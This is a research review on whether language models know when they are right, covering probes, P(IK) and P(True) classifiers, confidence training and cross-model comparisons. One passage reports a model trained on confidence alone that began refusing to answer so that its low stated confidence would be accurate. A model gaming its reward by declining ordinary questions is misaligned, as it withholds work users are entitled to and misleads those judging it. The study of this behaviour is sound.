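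In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the hidden state just after the answer, before the input had mentioned a choice, predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for choice and correctness were again almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. The stated confidence of a model like this may reflect a real internal state that is a poor guide to whether the model is right. Kumaran warns that a self-report may not track what it appears to describe.

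*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe of its hidden states. The two ranked the forecasts about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76, but the stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

Lin and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had information about its likely errors before fine-tuning but did not express it. The studies of later models make this plausible, because researchers found such information in models that state their confidence badly. These studies also show why good calibration is only indirect evidence of honest reporting. A model's stated confidence can come from a real internal state that has little to do with accuracy, so researchers need to check what training has connected the stated confidence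 to.

### Training models to state what a probe finds

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues examined a model before and after training it to state its confidence. They used reinforcement learning with the same reward as Damani and colleagues, which combines correctness with the Brier score. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

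Guo and colleagues then compared the model's hidden states before and after training, at the tokens where it wrote its confidence. The overall arrangement of these states was almost the same in every layer, so they concluded that training had sharpened a confidence-related structure the model already had. This supports Lin and colleagues' explanation, although a measure of overall similarity could miss a small change that greatly affects the stated number.

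In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer would be correct, using the model's hidden state just before it answered. To train the model to state this information itself, they replaced the stated confidence in its responses to 10,000 trivia questions with the probe's estimates, then fine-tuned it on the edited responses. On three other sets of factual questions, this reduced Qwen3-14B's average calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113.

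For comparison, Xi and colleagues used each question's success rate as the label. They trace this approach to Lin and colleagues, whose GPT-3 labels were averaged over a whole sub-task. The success rates were more accurate labels than the probe's estimates, but they produced a worse-calibrated model, with an error of 0.227. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's estimates depend only on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to use, while success rates also vary for reasons the hidden state does not capture, and the model can only memorize that variation.

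They checked this by keeping the probe's ranking of the training examples but giving them the same range of values as the success rates. The error was 0.145, much closer to the result with the probe's own estimates, so the probe's advantage came mostly from how it ordered the examples.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to express information already in its hidden states. But the information was mainly about which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. When Xi and colleagues labeled every answer to a question with the average of the probe's estimates, calibration error on the other question sets even fell, from 0.113 to 0.099.

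The probe also missed mistakes that the model made consistently. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions, asking each one four times with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% chance of being correct, and the model trained on the probe's estimates was overconfident too.

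## Anthropic's models trained to predict whether they know an answer

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to rate answers it had already given. Kadavath and colleagues wanted a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it knew the answer. They called this prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They began with an easier problem that needed no training. They showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true.

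### Asking a model whether its answer is true

The team used language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, then gave the model a new prompt with the question, that answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model then gives to option A.

The largest model was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence near the extremes. Its own answers were harder to judge. A model tends to sample answers that it gives a fair probability, so it often rates its mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

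At first the prompt contained six hand-written examples that resembled arithmetic, trivia and fill-in-the-blank questions, and none from the test itself. The 52-billion-parameter model gave its correct answers noticeably higher values of P(True) than its incorrect ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. Most were close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50% whether the answer was right or wrong.

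Adding 20 graded examples from the same test made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. One would expect this if the model mainly learned from the examples how often answers to such questions are correct.

Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model several of its own attempts at a question before asking it to judge one. In one example, they asked who was the third president of the United States, listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether James Monroe was right. Showing the model its other attempts clearly improved its judgments on all the tasks with short answers. It helped less with computer programs and worked math solutions, which are longer.

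P(True) is a judgment about the world, since whether Monroe was the third president does not depend on who proposed that answer. Whether a model knows the answer, which P(IK) estimates, depends on the model, so the researchers could find out only by testing it.

### Turning thirty attempts into labels

For each TriviaQA question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, which means each token was picked with the probability the model gave it. A program compared the answers with the accepted ones. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the researchers put the question into the training set 30 times, labeled "know" 20 times and "don't know" 10 times.

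Lin and colleagues had avoided right-or-wrong labels because GPT-3 would have learned to write whichever label was more common. Anthropic's team read a probability directly instead of having the model write one, so the mixture of labels did no harm. They trained with the log loss. If a share *q* of the labels say "know" and the model predicts *p*, the average loss is

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

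The slope of the average loss with respect to *p* is zero where $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, which means *p* = *q*. In the example, a prediction of two thirds has an average loss of 0.637, and an overconfident prediction of 90% has one of 0.838.

These labels are more specific than the ones used to train GPT-3, which were the same for every question in a sub-task. They are also noisy. When a model's true success rate on a question is 50%, its measured rate over 30 attempts is typically off by about 9 percentage points. The team found that unusually large training batches helped with the noise, and used batches of 7,680 labels, or 256 questions' worth.

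A model can often answer correctly without knowing the answer. Owain Evans pointed this out to the Anthropic team with the request "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is a product of two smaller whole numbers, and 74 of the 100 numbers qualify. A model that didn't know what "composite" meant and picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, and would get about 22 "know" labels out of 30. A P(IK) of 75% would accurately forecast its success, but it would be wrong to read it as "I probably know this".

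Random sampling can also lower the target for P(IK) when the model's most probable answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and spreads the remaining 60% over dozens of wrong ones. If it always gave its most probable answer, as GPT-3 did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, it would be right every time. But at temperature 1 it is right only 40% of the time, so its target for P(IK) is 40%.

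### A probability the model does not write

To produce P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a value head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. They fine-tuned the whole model together with the head. The head gives a value at every token, but they trained it only at the last token of the input and used the value there as P(IK).

The labels describe the original model, before this fine-tuning changed its weights. Yax and colleagues, who used a similar design on ten open-weight models, trained only a separate set of added weights. With those weights switched on, the network could predict its accuracy but could no longer answer questions.

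Anthropic's team also tried having the model state its confidence in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They hoped that after this training, a few examples in the prompt would make the model much better at predicting its success on unfamiliar tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so the team continued with the value head, but they thought the version in words was worth returning to.

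All the reported P(IK) results therefore come from the value head. They show how much a trained output layer can extract from a model, but not whether the model could state the probability in its reply. A user talking to the model would not see the value head's output.

### From trivia to other tasks

On new trivia questions, P(IK) worked well. The 52-billion-parameter classifier had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers then tested it on four other tasks:

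- Mixed arithmetic, with problems from 4 + 9 up to 622 × 363 − 596.
- LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word at the end of a story passage.
- Python functions from public code, which the model had to complete so that they passed their tests.
- GSM8K, the set of school math problems.

They trained a second classifier on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, so GSM8K was the only task it had not seen in training. The table gives the results for the largest model.

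| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

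For these scores, Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were correct. The Brier scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for single answers. A question with 20 correct answers counts as 1, so even an exact prediction of 67% has a penalty of (1 − 0.67)², or about 0.11. The penalty for an exact prediction never exceeds 0.25, because the prediction always falls on the same side of 50% as the label.

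After training on trivia alone, the classifier ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928. This may be because the arithmetic ranged from very easy to very hard. But its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia, because the probabilities were too high or too low even though their order was mostly right. Training on arithmetic as well raised the arithmetic AUROC only a little, to 0.987, but cut the Brier score by more than three quarters.

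Such a classifier is useful for choosing which half of a model's answers to a set of arithmetic questions to trust. It is much less useful for deciding whether to trust any one answer, because a P(IK) of 30% might correspond to a success rate far above 30%. In principle, mapping each score to the actual success rate, while keeping the scores in the same order, could correct this, but it would require questions from the new task with graded answers.

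On LAMBADA, the classifier ranked passages poorly, and the overall level of its probabilities was wrong. Its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always saying 50%. The researchers describe the calibration as "terrible" and say that the classifier gave uniformly low values, although the model could complete many of the passages. Including LAMBADA in the training improved the score to 0.108.

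P(IK) was mostly too low on the unfamiliar tasks. On GSM8K, however, it went from too low to generally too high when the classifier's training was widened to four tasks. The wider training also helped the classifier rank the problems, raising its AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. Its Brier score improved too, but this is hard to interpret because the model failed most of these problems, so a classifier that always predicted failure would also have scored well. Since the direction of the error depended on what else was in the training set, a developer could not fix P(IK) on a new task by always raising it.

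### Later tests of transfer

Underconfidence can be tolerable when a second model is available. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) uses P(IK) to decide whether a model with 8 billion parameters should answer a question or pass it to one with 70 billion. The classifier was trained on MMLU, a broad set of school and professional questions, and tested on GPQA, a set of much harder graduate-level questions. It assigned only 21 of the 448 questions to the smaller model, which answered 14 of them correctly, or 67%. With so few questions, the true rate could be well under 50% or above 80%. This caution avoided many errors by the smaller model, but it sent 95% of the questions to the larger one.

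*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports similar partial transfer for Qwen-14B. Its classifier was trained on a single set of school science questions but was still somewhat predictive of success on other subjects and on GSM8K.

Such results may occur because a trained predictor partly measures how much the model's answers vary. Variation would help predict correctness on many tasks, but the same amount of variation can accompany different success rates. Kadavath and colleagues measured variation directly by sampling 200 answers to each question and calculating their entropy, which is low when a model keeps giving the same answer. On trivia, questions that the model answered correctly tended to have lower entropy. On programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

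In Yax and colleagues' experiments, the predictions followed accuracy on familiar questions and consistency on unfamiliar ones. The predictions began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers attached the predictor to the middle of the network instead of the end, its predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. So the link with consistency did not depend on reading the answer probabilities from the network's output.

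In their results for Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. Each question had four options, and the predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing. But on many questions the model reliably chose the same wrong option, so its actual accuracy was close to zero, and its predictions for those questions were often high.

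On new tasks, Anthropic's classifier mostly underestimated how likely the model was to know the answer. As with GPT-3 on Multi-answer, this may be because a model looks uncertain when it has several right answers to choose from. It is unclear whether this happened on LAMBADA, since its answers are single words.

### Source texts and hints

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) can rise when the prompt supplies the answer, which should not happen if P(IK) is only a memory of which topics the model does well on. The 52-billion-parameter model gave the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" a P(IK) of 18%. When they added a Wikipedia passage before the question, stating that the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was founded in May 2013, P(IK) rose to 78%. The classifier had trained only on questions without source texts.

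They repeated the test on TriviaQA, which comes with a relevant Wikipedia article for each question. Adding the article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. The researchers presume this is because answers are easier to find in short articles.

These results show that P(IK) moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount. Judging the amount would require knowing how often the model answered correctly when given each article, which the researchers did not report. They also report no test with an article that covers the right subject but lacks the answer. A classifier that gave higher scores whenever the text and the question shared words would have passed the tests they ran.

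The hint experiments on GSM8K come closer to testing this. The researchers added a worked solution to each problem as a hint and cut it off at different points. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution, and it rose more steadily for the classifier trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. Neither was trained on GSM8K. A complete hint included the final answer, so a model that could read it should have been almost certain to succeed.

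They then tried bad hints, which were the model's own attempts at the same problem that had ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, which were solutions to other problems. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so extra mathematics in the prompt does not always raise it. Bad hints gave lower values than good ones but still "partially fooled" the classifier.

A bad hint contains the right names and numbers and a plausible chain of steps, so part of the rise with good hints probably came from those features and not from the hint being correct. A bad hint might even be expected to lower P(IK) below its level with no hint if the model were judging its chances properly, since a wrong solution can lead it to repeat the mistake. The researchers did not report how the hints affected the model's success.

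Kadavath and colleagues took the results as a sign that what a model stores in its weights during training is connected to what it reads in the prompt. They found it encouraging for the goal of honesty that P(IK) responded to both, because they had not trained the classifier to treat the two alike. They also compared two differently trained models to try to tell whether the classifier had learned what its own model knew or only how hard the questions were.

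### What answering adds

Models estimate P(IK) before seeing a proposed answer and P(True) after, and later researchers have directly compared confidence at these two points. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to state their chance of success before and after answering, without training them to do so. The estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before answering had an average AUROC of only 0.61 on both factual questions and mathematics, and 0.73 on logic. For five open-weight models, the figures were between 0.56 and 0.61. Confidence stated after answering usually predicted correctness better, especially on mathematics, though most of the gains were modest.

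If the confidence estimate comes after the answer, the model must produce a complete answer even when it isn't worth producing. In Kale's tests, waiting for the answer made the estimate 2.3 to 2.5 times as expensive. A system that uses the estimate to choose between models, or to decide whether to look something up, needs it before the model answers.

Kale trained probes on the open-weight models' hidden states. On factual questions, a probe that read the state before the answer had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.756 for one that read the state after the answer. The early probe improved to 0.731 when it was trained to predict the late probe's estimate instead of whether the answer was correct. The same change raised the early probe's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on mathematics. So some of the information in a model's hidden states after an answer was already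 predictable from the question.

Like Anthropic's classifier, these predictors generalized better to new tests than to new subjects. They carried over from one set of factual questions to another, but did substantially worse when Kale trained them on one domain, such as factual recall, and tested them on another, such as mathematics.

### P(IK) in words

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ConfTuner, returned to the version of P(IK) that Anthropic's team had set aside and used it as a training target for reinforcement learning. In *Confidence Before Answering*, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to write a probability before solving the problem. The model attempts each question several times during training, and the target probability is the share of attempts that are correct. Anthropic's label was the same quantity, but this target is updated as training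 changes what the model can do.

The answer and the confidence need separate rewards. When the researchers trained a model to answer correctly and then trained only its confidence, it began refusing to answer. Given a simple problem about parallel vectors, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. By not answering, it made its low confidence accurate. Anthropic's classifier could not improve its score this way, because its labels came from answers that the original model had already given.

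Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training both parts together. They used the squared gap between the stated confidence and the success rate to adjust only the tokens that state the confidence, and correctness to adjust only the tokens of the answer. The training questions were all math problems, so programming and factual questions test how well the confidence transfers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The probe in the middle row is the closest to Anthropic's method, although it reads a model whose weights stay fixed and which had already been trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly.

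| Confidence before answering | Math: AUROC | Math: calibration error | Code: AUROC | Code: calibration error | Factual: AUROC | Factual: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Stated, after training | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The probe was the best at ranking mathematics problems but failed on code. The probed model solved about 77% of the programming problems, so a calibration error of 0.71 means the probe's predictions were far too low, much as P(IK) was on LAMBADA. The trained model's stated confidence did better on code. This is some evidence that putting P(IK) into words need not make it transfer worse, although the probe and the stated confidence differed in many ways besides their output.

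On factual questions, the trained model's confidence was still not very useful as a probability. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.21 or less it would have scored by always giving its average accuracy, about 29%, as its confidence. The smaller models did better on these questions. Calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.14 for the model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.72 to 0.09 for the one with 1.5 billion.

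The practical gain was speed. The confidence was available after about 10 tokens, while a model trained to state its confidence after solving the problem used about 840 tokens on mathematics before stating it.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues trained their CALIBER models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning, using a different target for each. The target for the early confidence is the model's success rate over 32 attempts at the problem, as with P(IK). The target for the late confidence is whether the particular answer is correct, which is what P(True) estimates.

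They argue that each position needs its own target. For the early number, both targets favour the same prediction, the success rate, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Individual outcomes are only noisier. Anthropic's use of 30 labels per question depends on the same fact. Training the late number on the success rate would lose information about whether a particular answer is right, because the success rate is the same for a right and a wrong answer to one question.

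Swapping the two targets raised the calibration error of the late number on unfamiliar questions in every test. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA. The swap made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model on new mathematics problems of the kind used for training.

All of these scores are for the confidence given after reasoning. The averages for both positions show how much worse the earlier confidence could be. The models trained only on mathematics, so the other three sets are unfamiliar to them.

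| Model and questions | Accuracy | Before reasoning: right answers | Before reasoning: wrong answers | After reasoning: right answers | After reasoning: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 78.5% | 62.6% | 83.5% | 54.5% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 64.1% | 51.4% | 81.3% | 54.0% |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 40.8% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 42.9% | 37.2% | 46.8% | 33.9% |
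| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 93.6% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 64.6% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 52.5% |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 64.8% | 50.4% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 53.4% | 44.3% |

The smaller model learned something like P(IK). Weighting the averages by accuracy gives an overall early confidence of about 75% on mathematics and 59% on TriviaQA, each within four points of the model's success rate. On SimpleQA, its overall early confidence was about 37%, but it answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

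The larger model's early confidence was nearly constant, averaging between 88% and 93% on every set while accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%. On SimpleQA, its average confidence for right and wrong answers differed by 0.2 percentage points. The model's confidence after reasoning was much more informative, so it could still assess its answers.

The training schedule may be partly responsible. Finlay and colleagues found that the early confidence collapses to a few values if all the rewards are applied from the start, because every attempt at a question has the same target and the reward for matching it varies little. They therefore trained the early confidence alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model but only 100 with the larger one. The larger model's values were varied when this stage ended, but they may have narrowed again during the remaining 400 steps.

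A similar failure occurred when they trained the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning, in a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method. This was the near-constant predictor whose AUROC was 0.508 on mathematics, and it scored 0.495 on TriviaQA, no better than guessing. The simplified version applied the combined reward to the whole response instead of separating the confidence from the answer. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, combining the rewards reduced AUROC on programming problems from 0.74 to 0.52 but made almost no difference on mathematics or factual questions.

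## Two models compared: self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model can predict its own success without any information about itself. Language models learn from similar text and tend to fail on the same questions, so a predictor that has learned which questions are hard for models in general will correctly predict most of one model's failures. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that P(IK), their trained models' predicted chance of answering a question correctly, might reflect only this general difficulty.

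Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30, which leaves 10 that only A gets right and 10 that only B gets right. Someone who saw only B's results and predicted the same results for A would be right about 80 of the 100 questions. These predictions would have an AUROC of 0.79, as good as that of many trained predictors of a model's own success.

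A predictor can also use crude features of the questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that error rates often vary by subject, so a predictor that recognizes the subject can appear self-aware. BlenderBot's errors were also predictable without its hidden states, since a separate BERT model did as well as the calibrator that used them.

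A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that another model could not get from the question alone. Researchers have to compare at least two models to look for self-knowledge.

### Anthropic's two models

Kadavath and colleagues used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The models, called A and B, were about equally capable. The team trained each model to produce P(IK) for TriviaQA questions, using that model's own right and wrong answers.

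The two models succeeded and failed on many of the same questions, so the researchers looked at the test questions that only one of them got right. A was right on 650 of these and B on 826.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

A's P(IK) was 5.4 points higher than B's on the questions that only A got right, and 6.9 points lower on those that only B got right. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because both models would have given higher values to an easier group of questions. A difference in general confidence can't explain it either, because the more confident model would have given higher values to both groups.

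The effect is small, and both models' average P(IK) was below 50% even for the questions they got right. This may be partly because the questions were borderline. If a question counted as right when more than half of the sampled answers were correct, as in the team's other P(IK) scores, then a question that A gets right 55% of the time and B gets right 45% of the time would count as a success for A alone, even though the ideal P(IK) values would differ by only 10 points. Kadavath and colleagues did not publish the success rates for these questions, so it is unclear how much of the real difference between the models P(IK) captured.

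The crossover also doesn't show where the information came from. If A were better at sport and B at geography, each could have learned this from its training labels, and so could another model trained on the same labels.

In the second experiment, the team therefore varied the model and the record independently. They trained A on its own record and, separately, on B's, and trained B on each record in the same way. The table gives the AUROC of each of the four classifiers, with the Brier score in brackets.

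| Record used for training and testing | Starting from model A | Starting from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 0.8633 (0.1491) | 0.8631 (0.1497) |
| B's answers | 0.8460 (0.1582) | 0.8717 (0.1443) |

If the models have self-knowledge, each should be the better starting point for predicting its own answers. This was true of B, whose AUROC was 0.026 higher than A's on B's record. On A's record, the choice of starting model made no difference. The results were similar when the researchers used only the questions on which the models differed. The researchers called the findings "mixed but encouraging".

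The mixed result may have a simple explanation. Suppose that starting from the matching model raises AUROC by *s*, and that B is a better starting point than A by *g*, whichever record is used. The two comparisons then give

$$s - g = 0.0002 \qquad s + g = 0.0257$$

so *s* and *g* are both about 0.013. On this reading, both models had the same small advantage in predicting themselves, but B's general superiority cancelled it on A's record. Chance could also have produced the pattern, since the scores come from only four classifiers and have no error bars.

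### Other models as judges

Later researchers found that a model can often judge whether an unrelated model's answers are correct as well as that model can itself. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned open-weight models on about 20,000 graded answers to estimate whether an answer was correct. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at telling LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers concluded that such estimates are probably not specific to the model that gave the answers.

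Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much a predictor could learn from the questions alone. They replaced all the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so the answers no longer explained the grades. The resulting predictor did much worse than one trained on the real answers, but about as well as a small network that read the unmodified model's hidden states.

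Unlike P(IK), these predictors take the proposed answer as input. Mistral may have judged LLaMA's answers well because it had learned the right answers and could detect when LLaMA's differed. This would make Mistral a useful checker, but it wouldn't show that LLaMA lacked information about itself.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison both with and without the answer. Models wrote free-form responses to questions from MMLU, a broad set of school and professional questions, and another model graded the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each predictor on nearly 10,000 graded examples from a single model and tested it on about 3,500 more. The table gives the AUROC for two pairs of models.

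| Model being predicted | Question only: by itself | Question only: by the other model | With response: by itself | With response: by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (paired with Llama3-70B) | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B (paired with Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (paired with Llama3.1-8B) | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Llama3.1-8B (paired with Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.775 | 0.804 |

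When the predictors saw the response, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether either model's answer was right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama3-70B.

When given only the question, the large models produced much the same mixed result as Anthropic's. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, and the two were about equally good at predicting Llama's. The calculation used above for A and B gives self-prediction an average advantage of about 0.013 for the large pair, 0.009 for the small pair, and 0.005 for a third pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a test of this size, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have "little to no privileged information about their own correctness".

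When Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted from the question whether Llama would be right, their predictions were correct 77.6% and 78.2% of the time. The paper emphasizes this comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama was right about 78% of the time and predicting success for every question would have done equally well. The AUROC figures don't have this problem.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence that much of the predictable difficulty is shared across models. They trained a Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models and compared it with one trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. The general predictor forecast Llama's success from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for the specialized one. The general predictor had eight times as many training examples, but most of the extra ones described other models' successes and failures.

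Different models' untrained confidence judgments are also similar. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, they also asked the model 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. The average judgment of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own confidence did in six cases, and almost equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average judgment and 0.622 for the model's own.

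The group's judgment was most useful for questions that nearly all or almost none of the models could answer. On the factual questions, the correlation between the models' shared confidence and their shared performance was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which the models mostly agreed.

### How agreement hides self-knowledge

If two models usually succeed on the same questions, comparing them can miss self-knowledge that both have. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this may explain the earlier negative results. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

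Suppose that each model's hidden states indicate whether that model has retrieved a fact from memory. Llama and Gemma have usually learned the same facts, so Gemma's hidden states will also predict Llama's success fairly well. A probe of Gemma's hidden states might then do as well as a probe of Llama's, even though each model's hidden states contain information only about that model.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states at the end of a question, before the model answered. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states.

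They then tested the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. General difficulty doesn't help on these questions, because each was easy enough for one model and too hard for the other. Gemma's signal about itself is misleading for predicting Llama, because Gemma fails wherever Llama succeeds. The researchers still trained the probes on all the questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, a probe of Gemma could have learned to reverse Gemma's signal and predict Llama well without any information from Llama.

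The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe of the model's own hidden states than for the best probe of another model's. The results come from a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen3-32B. HotpotQA counts as factual here because the models received no source documents. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Model being predicted | TriviaQA: all questions | TriviaQA: disagreements | HotpotQA: all questions | HotpotQA: disagreements | MATH: disagreements |
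|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting itself. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best at predicting other models, so this advantage may just mean that Gemma represents questions better.

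On factual disagreements, all three smaller models had an advantage, including on a third dataset, Mintaka. In the main version of the test, which left out Qwen3-32B, the advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The gain in AUROC itself was between 0.015 and 0.034 for these models.

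They found no such advantage in mathematics. On a second set of problems, GSM1K, probes of other models did better at most layers, although the disagreement subsets contained only 142 to 216 questions. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts.

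The measured self-knowledge was weak. AUROC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, can be calculated from the published gains and percentages. On factual disagreements, the three smaller models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57. On the full test sets, scores were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80.

The disagreement subset can also exaggerate a model's advantage. When Gemma and Llama disagree, a probe of Gemma that relies partly on Gemma's signal about itself will do worse than guessing at predicting whether Llama is right. The Llama probe's lead then combines the value of Llama's signal about itself with the harm done by Gemma's. Either effect would show that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but the size of the lead doesn't show how useful that information is. On ordinary questions, a probe of another model usually predicted correctness just as well.

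Anthropic's first experiment also looked separately at the trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for one model and 826 for the other. It found a small effect in the same direction, so the two studies agree on factual questions despite their different methods.

Failing to find self-knowledge is weak evidence against it when models hardly differ. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. For accuracy across academic subjects, the share was about 4%, because the models largely found the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore barely improve predictions of a model's accuracy by subject. It could help more with individual questions, since the models in Ashuach and colleagues' tests disagreed on at least a fifth of them.

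Information specific to one model can also come from its past results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from a model's record on similar tasks. To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared each question only with others that the same share of three other models had solved. The estimates still separated right from wrong answers better than guessing in 35 of 36 tests. Another model's record did not provide the same information.

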